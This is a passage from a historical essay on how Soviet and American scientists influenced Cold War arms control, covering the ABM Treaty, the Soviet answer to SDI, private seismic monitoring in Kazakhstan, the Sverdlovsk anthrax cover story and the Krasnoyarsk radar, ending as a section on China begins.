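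The Americans tried to show that the arms race they feared had already begun. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences. Shchukin disagreed that defences had triggered this, and repeated at length the Soviet view that improving defences was perfectly moral. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, accepted that defences might affect the number of missiles a rival built, but not their quality. When the Americans suggested keeping ABM systems "thin", meaning too small to upset the balance, Shchukin replied that a thin system would be a cobweb that stopped nothing.

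The Americans had also changed their position. In 1964 they had wanted to ban only defences, but now Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, brought a discussion paper that accepted the Soviet preference for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. The paper listed four options, and the Soviet historian Vladimir Khvostov chose simultaneous limits on both. Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with the change. In 1972 the two governments signed a package limiting both kinds of weapons, so the Americans had also learned from the Soviet side.

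Millionshchikov would not yet take the matter to Soviet leaders. He said that if he recommended it to a leader, the leader would examine him "as if he were a student", and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. He and Doty listed questions for further study, beginning with whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on ABMs.

His caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Americans had persuaded him in 1964. He may have accepted only part of their argument, or he may have hidden his opinion from the generals in the back row. His remark shows that he thought he could put a proposal to a leader in person, but that he would have to defend it alone and would face the consequences if he failed.

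What happened next is less clear. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders delayed official talks during 1967 and 1968 by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks again. In 1970 American negotiators proposed allowing each country to defend only its capital. Kissinger, by then national security adviser, apparently expected a refusal. But the National Security Archive notes that the Soviet government had decided that an ABM race was against its interests, and the offer would let it keep the Moscow system. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they reduced to one in 1974.

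In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in the later exchanges, credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government. Both men had the connections to do so. Their superior Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, gave the visiting Americans lunch in December 1967, and Rani reports that the Academy's president argued for a strategy of deterrence at a key meeting on offensive forces. Political leaders also noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about ABMs at a conference in 1967. But Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leaders about ABMs.

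In his 1972 report to the Academy, Millionshchikov named the ABM Treaty as a result of Pugwash proposals. Evangelista quoted the report in lecture slides for the ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste. Millionshchikov's claim is weak evidence because the report was meant to secure continued support, and he also gave Pugwash credit for five other treaties, including those on biological weapons and the seabed.

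The leaders may simply have given up a system that did not work. The Moscow system was designed for an attack by only six or seven missiles and was "hopelessly inadequate", according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If Soviet advisers knew this, limiting ABMs meant giving up little to get an agreement that Leonid Brezhnev wanted anyway. Rani thinks it about equally likely that enough optimism about the technology remained for the scientists' warnings to have been crucial. That estimate seems fair on the present evidence, and it makes the most celebrated success of unofficial talks only probable.

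### The answer to Reagan's missile defence plan

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, included plans for lasers and other weapons in orbit. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build something similar.

In the late 1960s a Soviet institute suggested shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams. According to *An appreciation*, an obituary of the physicist Evgeny Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), the Central Committee reviewed a plan for orbiting interceptors in about 1980 and rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable. Velikhov took part in that review. He was a vice-president of the Academy, an expert on powerful lasers and an adviser to the Central Committee on weapons technology. In 1983 he led another critical review,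 of Soviet proposals for laser defences.

That spring Velikhov also founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute, Andrei Kokoshin, a military specialist at Georgi Arbatov's institute, and Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a popular television programme. Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate himself and a new generation of Soviet scientists about arms control. He also wanted to reopen the 1960s debate about missile defence with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would argue against it and use American scientists to reach Washington.

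The Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, answered directly. Its director, Jeremy Stone, had travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the ABM Treaty. He and von Hippel, the federation's chairman, replied that they had not. The federation was taking part in a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, but it accepted Velikhov's invitation and sent a delegation in November 1983.

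Velikhov was already talking to Americans through CISAC. Early in 1983 he had discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and CISAC member. In August the Soviet government stopped testing such weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. Von Hippel thinks that the talks helped persuade the government to do this, and that the draft drew a good deal on a model treaty by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. If he is right, an idea from unofficial talks entered a Soviet proposal within months, under Yuri Andropov and before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

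Garwin explained the weaknesses of the American SDI designs to his Soviet colleagues. Huge laser stations in orbit would be easy targets, and real warheads would be difficult to tell from lightweight decoys in space. In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a report recommending an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would defeat a space defence with countermeasures that cost far less than the defence. The group worked from designs in American magazines and rough physics calculations. When the committee later published its analysis as a book, angry Soviet citizens wrote in to demand that the state prosecute its members for revealing how the country would defeat Star Wars, but the government ignored them.

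Velikhov, the committee's chairman, had easy access to the leadership. Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Andropov had brought Velikhov into working groups of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, to London, and he became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. After Velikhov and Sagdeev briefed him, Gorbachev told *Time* magazine in September 1985 that effective missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years the government phased out most of the Soviet programmes that resembled SDI, according to von Hippel's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013).

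The Soviet government took longer to stop bargaining over SDI. It offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States stayed within the ABM Treaty, but Reagan refused to limit his programme. Velikhov and Sagdeev privately urged Gorbachev to drop the condition. In February 1987 Sakharov, recently back from exile, made the same case publicly at a forum Velikhov organised in Moscow. He called space weapons a "Maginot Line in space", referring to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also wrote to him that month recommending the change. Gorbachev agreed, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

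By then SDI looked less dangerous because an increasingly sceptical US Congress had confined it to research. So the Soviet concession followed a change in Washington as well as the arguments in Moscow. Velikhov had originally planned to influence American opinion, but by von Hippel's account the committee's direct effect on the American debate was negligible.

It is hard to tell how much the Americans changed Soviet opinion about space defences. The review of about 1980 had reached the main conclusion before Reagan spoke and Velikhov's committee existed. Garwin and others supplied details and gave Soviet sceptics confidence that leading American physicists agreed with them. That would have helped Velikhov argue against Soviet weapons designers, who had their own space systems to promote.

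### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring on its territory for decades. This was one reason the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground explosions, since American opponents of a wider ban said the Soviet Union could cheat with small tests that instruments abroad would miss. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that Soviet nuclear testing would stop for the rest of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. Reagan's officials declined, saying among other things that nobody could verify the halt.

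Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a non-governmental group might monitor the Soviet test site. They were on a bus in Copenhagen that autumn, during a conference in honour of the physicist Niels Bohr. Von Hippel says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, that Velikhov wanted "a credible third party". In another recollection of the conversation, Velikhov said "We do not need anyone's permission", but permission turned out to be necessary.

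Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was developing a similar plan to put private monitoring stations in both countries, but he learned that the Soviet Foreign Ministry would not accept them. Stone advised him to try the Academy instead, and in March 1986 he described the idea to a visiting Soviet delegation in Virginia, which liked it. Von Hippel has wondered whether Kokoshin passed Cochran's proposal to Velikhov before the Copenhagen conversation. Kokoshin would have had to hear of the plan some other way, because the Virginia meeting took place months after that conversation. It seems more likely that both men had the idea independently.

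In April 1986 von Hippel and a group of foreign parliamentarians met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements over tea, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He then took the group to Velikhov, who immediately asked, "Do you have any good ideas?" Von Hippel and Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

Three proposals were under consideration in May. The parliamentarians would act only if the United States joined the testing halt, and a US Geological Survey scientist's plan needed Reagan's support. Only the NRDC's proposal could start at once. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement on behalf of the Academy, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. He urged the Americans to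 return within about a month.

They arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. At some point Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, where many members objected to opening a military area when the United States had offered nothing in return. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

This story comes from Velikhov, by way of von Hippel, and it is unclear from the accounts who approved the project over that weekend in May. On the website Gadfly, an acquaintance of Charles Archambeau, the project's scientific director, recalls hearing that Velikhov had offered to "ask the Chief", meaning Gorbachev. If Gorbachev had already agreed, he may have asked Velikhov the question partly for the rest of the Politburo to hear. Either way, Velikhov had made it impossible to refuse without expelling foreign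 scientists in front of the international press.

The team set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, first on the surface and later in boreholes 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. The Soviet Union was not testing during the first seven months, so the Americans had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They measured the natural noise and later used chemical explosions, including one of 20 tons, to test how well the rock carried seismic waves. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake specialists normally used, because small explosions are easier to distinguish at those frequencies. In 1979 a Norwegian array 4,000 kilometres away had picked up a half-kiloton blast at Semipalatinsk during an earthquake. The blast was invisible at about 1 to 3 cycles per second but stood out at 3 to 5. Von Hippel showed this recording to Gorbachev in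 person in July 1986.

So the new stations improved a method that already worked at long range. They mattered mainly because the Soviet government had accepted foreign instruments on its soil, more than a year before the missile treaty of December 1987. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest nuclear tests, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had worked on the measure, called the result "a complete surprise" in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*.

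### Evangelista's explanation

Evangelista's point to Spencer, that ideas rarely reached the top but were carried out once they did, is part of a wider theory about foreign influence on centralised states. A foreign scientist needed a Soviet sponsor whom the leader trusted, but after that no parliament or opposition party could block the idea. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) applies this theory to Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences, and finds that, paradoxically, supporters of disarmament achieved less once they were freer to promote their policies.

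The seismic project is a good example of this. The instruments arrived in the Soviet Union about two months after the workshop, while Soviet seismologists waited two years to work in Nevada. Anyone could lobby Congress, but after supporters of a testing halt won a House vote in August 1986, they needed six more years to get a law.

Mistaken ideas could reach Soviet leaders just as quickly. In the autumn of 1987 the head of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that a ship carrying nuclear weapons would leave a detectable trail of radioactive argon in the air, which would help to verify limits on naval missiles. Sagdeev wanted to calculate whether the signal would stand out from the background. Velikhov agreed, but he had already told Gorbachev that the problem was solved, and Gorbachev announced the discovery to the world. The government ordered a national programme. Several scientists, including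 the head of a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but by Sagdeev's account officials kept the letter from him. When Soviet and American scientists tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in 1989, the argon method failed, while a neutron detector on a helicopter worked at up to 70 metres.

The theory explains timing less well. The ABM argument took eight years to produce a treaty, and the structure of the state does not explain why the argument fared better in 1970 than in 1967. The state could act quickly when the leader insisted, but he could not insist on everything, and even with Gorbachev's backing Velikhov did not always get his way. In 1987 officials refused his request to show Americans a laser site in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon considered a threat, and they relented only in 1989.

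### Rival explanations

Other writers explain the same decisions without giving much credit to unofficial talks. The publisher of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges in its description of the book that many observers believe the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. American pressure explains why certain questions arose when they did. Foster and later Johnson pressed for arms talks, Reagan's speech forced Moscow to think about space defences, and American charges of cheating gave Velikhov a reason to invite monitors. Pressure best explains the ABM Treaty, because the United States was proposing limits and could build its own system if Moscow refused. It does not explain the seismic agreement well, since Reagan's government did not want a test ban and had not asked for private monitors.

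Economic strain is most convincing as an explanation of the Soviet response to SDI, since a country short of money had an obvious reason to prefer cheap decoys to laser stations. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev and his allies adopted strategic ideas that suited their domestic programme, which required lower military spending and calmer relations with the West. On this view, the scientists supplied a respectable argument for something the leadership already needed to do. But economic strain does not explain every detail. The Soviet Union could have saved the same money while still insisting on limits to SDI, as it did until 1987, and letting in a few seismologists saved it almost nothing.

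Gorbachev's convictions best explain why the seismic project survived. He had stopped testing before Velikhov spoke to von Hippel in Copenhagen, and he overrode colleagues who disliked the monitoring. His predecessors had some of the same advisers. Velikhov had worked with Andropov and had persuaded Konstantin Chernenko to sign letters to American scientists, yet neither leader opened a test site. This explanation is compatible with Evangelista's, because a sponsor needs a leader willing to listen. It cannot apply to the ABM Treaty, which Brezhnev's government signed thirteen years before Gorbachev took power.

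Soviet experts also reached some of these conclusions on their own. Given the review of about 1980, this is the strongest objection to the claim that Americans influenced the Soviet response to SDI. The objection also partly applies to the ABM Treaty, because the Moscow system's failings would have been apparent to Soviet engineers, and Rani notes that some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against ABMs after reading American writings and thinking for themselves. Velikhov may have been the first to think of the seismic project, but he needed foreigners to carry it out, because nobody in Washington would have believed Soviet scientists monitoring their own government.

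Documents could settle much of this. For the ABM Treaty, historians would need the technical assessments that Soviet leaders received between 1967 and 1970. If these described the Moscow system as useless without mentioning the danger of an arms race, the American argument probably made little difference. Soviet statements to American negotiators cannot settle the question, since diplomats may have borrowed American reasoning to make agreement easier. For SDI, comparing the 1980 review with the committee's 1984 report would show which objections were new and whether they came from Garwin. Budget papers might also show whether ministries were already cutting the laser programmes before Velikhov and Sagdeev briefed Gorbachev. For the seismic agreement, the Politburo's minutes for May to July 1986 could show who gave permission and when.

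The evidence now available supports Evangelista's account most strongly on the seismic agreement and makes it plausible on the ABM Treaty. The account is better at explaining how advice on responding to SDI reached Gorbachev than where that advice came from.

### Insiders with permission

The Soviet scientists who mattered most in these cases held high office. Millionshchikov and later Velikhov were vice-presidents of the Academy, and Velikhov advised the party on weapons. Their American partners knew this and did not expect privacy. Garwin recalled that when the Soviet members of the study group left the room during a Moscow meeting, Velikhov assured the Americans that "no word would be missed", which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

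Velikhov's committee publicly attacked an American weapons programme in 1983, and in the same year he told his own government that Soviet laser defences would not work either. He based that judgement on the physics and gave it to people who could end his career. The Americans could see only his public role at the time. An observer could reasonably have called him an official spokesperson, because his government also opposed the American programme and the committee's appeals for peace had obvious propaganda value for Moscow. Von Hippel learned only later that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers.

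Official backing gave such men the chance to use their judgement. Because Velikhov was allowed to meet foreigners, he heard new arguments and found in Cochran a partner with money and equipment. His standing at home was high enough that Gorbachev would hear him out. Velikhov used this freedom only on questions where the leadership was undecided or could change its mind without embarrassment.

Sakharov is a partial exception, since he held no office when he spoke at the forum against linking arms cuts to SDI. His public argument helped because nobody there rebutted it effectively. But Gorbachev had allowed him to return from exile, Velikhov had organised the forum, and two of Gorbachev's science advisers had already made the same argument to Gorbachev in private.

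## When Soviet experts passed on false official accounts

Velikhov could discuss missile defence with Americans fairly openly, but other Soviet experts had to answer questions about programmes whose existence their government denied. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed city of 1.2 million in the Urals, died of anthrax after breathing in spores from a military laboratory. Soviet physicians told American scientists that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and some eminent Americans believed them.

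The cause mattered because both countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons. An escape from a military laboratory would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

### Contaminated meat

An émigré magazine in Frankfurt published the first detailed report in January 1980, describing an explosion at a military facility and about a thousand deaths. In March the Soviet Foreign Ministry told the US embassy that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had eaten illegally sold meat. Two Moscow specialists, the epidemiologist Ivan Bezdenezhnykh and the infectious-disease physician Vladimir Nikiforov, gave the same explanation in a Soviet medical journal that May, without mentioning any deaths.

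Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, wanted to investigate in Sverdlovsk. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists requests from 1983 onwards, many sent through Martin Kaplan of Pugwash, and a Soviet refusal in May 1986. That August the Soviet embassy invited him to Moscow instead. In *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, Meselson (1986) recorded three days of talks with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979: Bezdenezhnykh, Nikiforov, Nikiforov's assistant Olga Yampolskaya, and Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had directed the response.

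In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third physician, V. P. Sergiev, presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. More than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists took part. Meselson (1988) summarised the account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The physicians said that fodder was scarce that winter, so the authorities sold private owners a feed supplement made from ground bones. They said a plant at Aramil, outside the city, had failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot properly. Workers kept no record of sterilisation times and moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. Animals caught anthrax from the feed, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat without a veterinary inspection. By their account 96 people fell ill, 79 with intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and 17 with the skin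 form.

### Why American scientists found it plausible

Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He wrote that further Soviet cooperation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel-winning biologist who led CISAC's group on biological weapons, had judged the account "very likely to be true" after a trip to Moscow in 1986, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later wrote in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that they had thought the physicians made a plausible case that needed more evidence. Meselson asked for more evidence in 1988, but he also said that it was the American version that needed "careful and objective review".

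Much of what the physicians said was true. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and in 1927 infected sausage had killed 27 people in another Russian city. Sheep and cattle died near Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Health workers seized meat, vaccinated tens of thousands of people and distributed leaflets about the danger. The physicians gave Meselson original copies of the leaflets. They admitted to negligence at the Aramil plant and poor veterinary supervision, which made them sound frank.

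The length of the epidemic also misled people. Guillemin (2002) explains in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* that specialists at the time expected inhaled anthrax to kill within two or three days of exposure. However, new cases in Sverdlovsk kept appearing for about six weeks. Burgasov said that people had stored the meat in refrigerators and eaten it gradually, which seemed to explain the late cases better than a single cloud of spores did. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, took part in the later investigation.

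The US government's own mistakes made the Soviet physicians' account easier to believe. American documents collected by the National Security Archive include estimates of up to 2,000 deaths and a claim that the Soviet authorities had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak. The field study later found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. Washington was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Meselson had helped to discredit that charge, so he had reason to distrust the same agencies on Sverdlovsk.

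CIA analysts were not persuaded, and titled their report on the 1988 presentations *The Deception Continues*. State Department officials had complained in 1986 that Meselson did not ask the physicians "tough questions". The officials were right that the outbreak came from the laboratory, although Meselson had been right to doubt several details they offered as proof.

### Tissue samples, names and wind

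Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist in Sverdlovsk, identified anthrax on 10 April 1979 while examining the body of a 37-year-old man. The next day her younger colleague Lev Grinberg saw severe bleeding in the lungs and lymph nodes of three dead women. *Epidemic of Mystery*, the prologue to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes both examinations. KGB officers later took the hospital records, but the two pathologists hid notes on 42 victims and kept tissue from them in paraffin blocks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American pathologists examined the tissue with them. The Independent reported that the tissue showed victims had inhaled the spores.

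In 1990, local doctors began to question the meat story in the Russian press. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt. Yeltsin could also gain politically by blaming the old security services. His statement was a strong reason to investigate, but it did not establish when the spores had escaped or where they had gone.

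Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. They started with a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB records so that the Russian government could compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and victims' relatives. This gave them 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

A map of home addresses showed a cluster in the south of the city, but about a third of the dead had lived elsewhere. This was consistent with people buying meat in one district and carrying it home. Guillemin therefore asked the families where each victim had been during the day in the first week of April. The team could place 66 people, living and dead, and 60 of them had been within a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, the military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city.

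Five of the victims did not live or regularly work in that part of the city. They were army reservists taking classes at Compound 32, the base next door. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April and the reservists went home each evening, so they probably breathed in the spores during the daytime that week.

The team then compared the strip with wind readings from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month came from that direction. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated feed could have killed these animals, but it would have been a remarkable coincidence for all six villages to lie downwind of a germ laboratory.

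The findings also showed that the late cases, which had seemed to favour meat as the source, were compatible with a single release. If everyone inhaled spores on 2 April, the longest interval between exposure and illness among those who died was 43 days. Older experiments on monkeys had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

The size and cause of the leak remain uncertain. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, whereas American weapons specialists argued that pounds had escaped. A large release would be stronger evidence of weapons production. The usual explanation for the leak is that workers failed to replace a filter. Guillemin warned in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, knew about the accident only from rumour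 and a colleague. A retired counter-intelligence officer separately told a Russian journalist that people had mentioned the filter in intercepted telephone calls.

Russian officers continued to deny the leak. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev asked how people could have fallen ill 50 kilometres away when nobody on the base had. But the government's list of the dead included five people who lived in Compound 19.

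### Which speakers knew

Some people in Sverdlovsk knew at once that the meat story was false. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues considered it "utter nonsense", because the timing and distribution of cases pointed to a single airborne release. They still spent months seizing and testing meat. But Romanenko did not present the story to Americans, and those who did were in different positions.

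Burgasov had the most reason to know the truth, because he had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s. On 12 April 1979, a day after a laboratory test confirmed anthrax, he told the city's doctors that the source was meat from a village about 15 kilometres away. Nobody could have traced the outbreak properly by then. He may have been repeating what the army told him, but he knew what sort of work the compound did.

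Nikiforov is harder to judge. He told Meselson that the victims' lungs were free of haemorrhage, although Abramova had reported her findings to him at that meeting on 12 April. He and Yampolskaya met Lederberg's group in October 1986. According to Rusten's notes, *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya* (1986), he conceded some bleeding in the lungs when the Americans asked about one patient. Still, anthrax can spread so widely through the body that an autopsy may not immediately show how the bacteria entered. Nikiforov could have convinced himself that the infection began in the intestines, or he could have chosen photographs that would make others think so.

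Yampolskaya probably believed the meat story. She had treated patients in intensive care, and she told Lederberg's group that she learned the epidemiological data only when Bezdenezhnykh presented them to Meselson that August. She later worked on the field study and co-wrote the article that disproved the meat story.

The Americans could hardly have told these speakers apart by their manner, because a doctor describing patients she had treated and a deputy minister protecting a secret could both give the same explanation with confidence. The Americans had met several witnesses, but the evidence about meat came mainly from Bezdenezhnykh, who died a few weeks after Meselson's visit.

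The American notes do contain one warning sign. In August the physicians told Meselson that no household had more than one case, but in October Nikiforov told Lederberg's group that perhaps ten families did. The number mattered because families who shared infected meat should often have fallen ill together. Nikiforov was speaking from memory and offered to check, but Meselson's 1988 article gives neither figure.

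The physicians attributed almost a third of the intestinal cases to infected carcasses delivered to a ceramics factory on 8 April. By their own count, 22 patients had entered hospital before that day. If any of them worked at the factory, the carcasses could not have made them ill. A list of the factory's patients and the dates they fell sick would also have tested the story, though it could not have shown which speaker was lying.

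Looking back in 2021, Meselson said that one could take "a completely crazy story and make it plausible" through its design.

### Weapons scientists and the academies' talks

The Sverdlovsk laboratory was part of a much larger programme. In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership expanded its work on biological weapons just as it was joining the treaty against them. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production plants did this work under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Defence Ministry had five more facilities.

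CISAC's biological group held the first of its talks with the Soviet Academy on controlling biological weapons in October 1986, at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow (National Academy of Sciences, 1986). The institute's director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy, was abroad at the time. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, identify him as one of the scientists who persuaded the leadership to expand the programme.

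It is less clear whether any of the Soviet delegates had worked on weapons. The two academies met again in Washington in May 1988, in London in April 1989, and in Moscow and Leningrad in October 1989. The National Academy of Sciences (1989) reports that an army colonel was among the Soviet participants at the last meeting and that the Americans visited the Institute of Military Medicine. Neither fact proves a connection with weapons, since the treaty allowed defensive research. An op-ed at the Virtual Biosecurity Center blames "a small coterie of scientists" at the top of the Academy for helping to keep the programme going, which implicates the Academy's leaders more than its delegates.

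Even a delegate who had done such work might not have understood its purpose. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes a system of "legends", cover stories that presented secret work as peaceful or defensive. For example, officials could explain research on a dangerous virus as vaccine development. Most of the scientists and technicians did not know about the programme as a whole, so they could have told foreigners in good faith that their research was defensive.

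Vladimir Pasechnik did know about the Soviet biological weapons programme, because he directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, in Leningrad. The American delegation visited Leningrad on 7 October 1989. Later that month Pasechnik defected to Britain and began to describe the programme, including its work on genetically engineered pathogens.

The talks may have helped indirectly. The Soviet delegation in May 1988 included an A. Yablokov, almost certainly the biologist Alexei Yablokov, and Meselson attended as an observer. Alexei Yablokov, who was Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health in 1992, wrote the letters of introduction that helped Meselson's team work in Sverdlovsk.

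### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, which the treaty permitted. American officials replied that it looked almost identical to known Soviet early-warning radars, and some suspected it would direct interceptors in a nuclear war.

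In September 1987 three Democratic congressmen went to see the radar with congressional staff and journalists, on a visit Velikhov had helped to arrange. They walked through an unfinished building and took hundreds of photographs. The workmanship was poor, and the structure had no protection against nuclear attack, so it was unlikely to be a battle-management centre. The visitors said the radar did not yet violate the treaty because it was incomplete. They could not establish its purpose because the building had no working electronics.

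The visit did more to correct American exaggeration than to disprove the Soviet account. The strongest evidence against that account was still the radar's position and direction, which satellites had already recorded. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about it. That may have been partly an excuse, but given the secrecy inside the Soviet government, some officials may have defended the radar without knowing its purpose.

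### The KGB and nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause severe cooling. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said in Pete Earley's 2008 book *Comrade J* that the KGB had promoted the theory to turn Europeans against new American missiles. The strongest version of the claim is that the KGB invented the theory and Western scientists spread it without realising where it came from.

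The history of the research makes that unlikely. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and the American John Birks published an influential calculation of the smoke that fires in a nuclear war would produce. The next year five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, modelled the cooling and published their assumptions, which other Western researchers tested. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at an American atmospheric research centre, used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. The main Soviet modellers used a climate model adapted from an American one.

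Tretyakov may have been right that the KGB publicised the theory. It suited Soviet campaigns against American missiles, and Soviet scientists had official encouragement to talk about it. But he was describing an operation he had not run, and publicity would not explain why researchers outside Soviet control could reproduce the basic effect. They could also find errors in the early estimates without Soviet help.

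### When talking was not enough

The false accounts of Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk both protected secret military programmes. Shevardnadze's conduct suggests that the leadership was more willing to admit what foreigners could already see. Two months after he admitted the radar violation, Soviet officials decided to keep attributing Sverdlovsk to natural causes. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to tell the West that the accident was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict earlier statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and the ministry withdrew the wording.

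In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested, using what Pasechnik had revealed. A Politburo member then sent Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme, so even the president could not rely on official accounts. In August Shevardnadze falsely told the US secretary of state, James Baker, in a private conversation, "We have no biological weapons."

British and American experts finally visited some of the facilities in January 1991. Their hosts still denied having a weapons programme, but the visitors left more suspicious than before. At Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team needed wind readings, which came from an archive in Colorado, a list of the dead, and permission to ask their families where the victims had been on 2 April. The physicians had not given the Americans the list or the permission in Moscow or Washington. The team did not need a confession or interviews inside Compound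 19.

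## What nuclear talks with China revealed about its experts

China first sent a scientist to Pugwash in 1957, and the premier briefed him before he left. Since then Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons with foreigners under controls much like the Soviet ones. In time they became surprisingly open about arguments in Beijing, but they seem to have had less influence there than Velikhov had in Moscow. Their best-known assurance, that China would not seek nuclear parity with the United States, has become harder to rely on as the Chinese arsenal has grown.

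### Zhou Peiyuan at Pugwash

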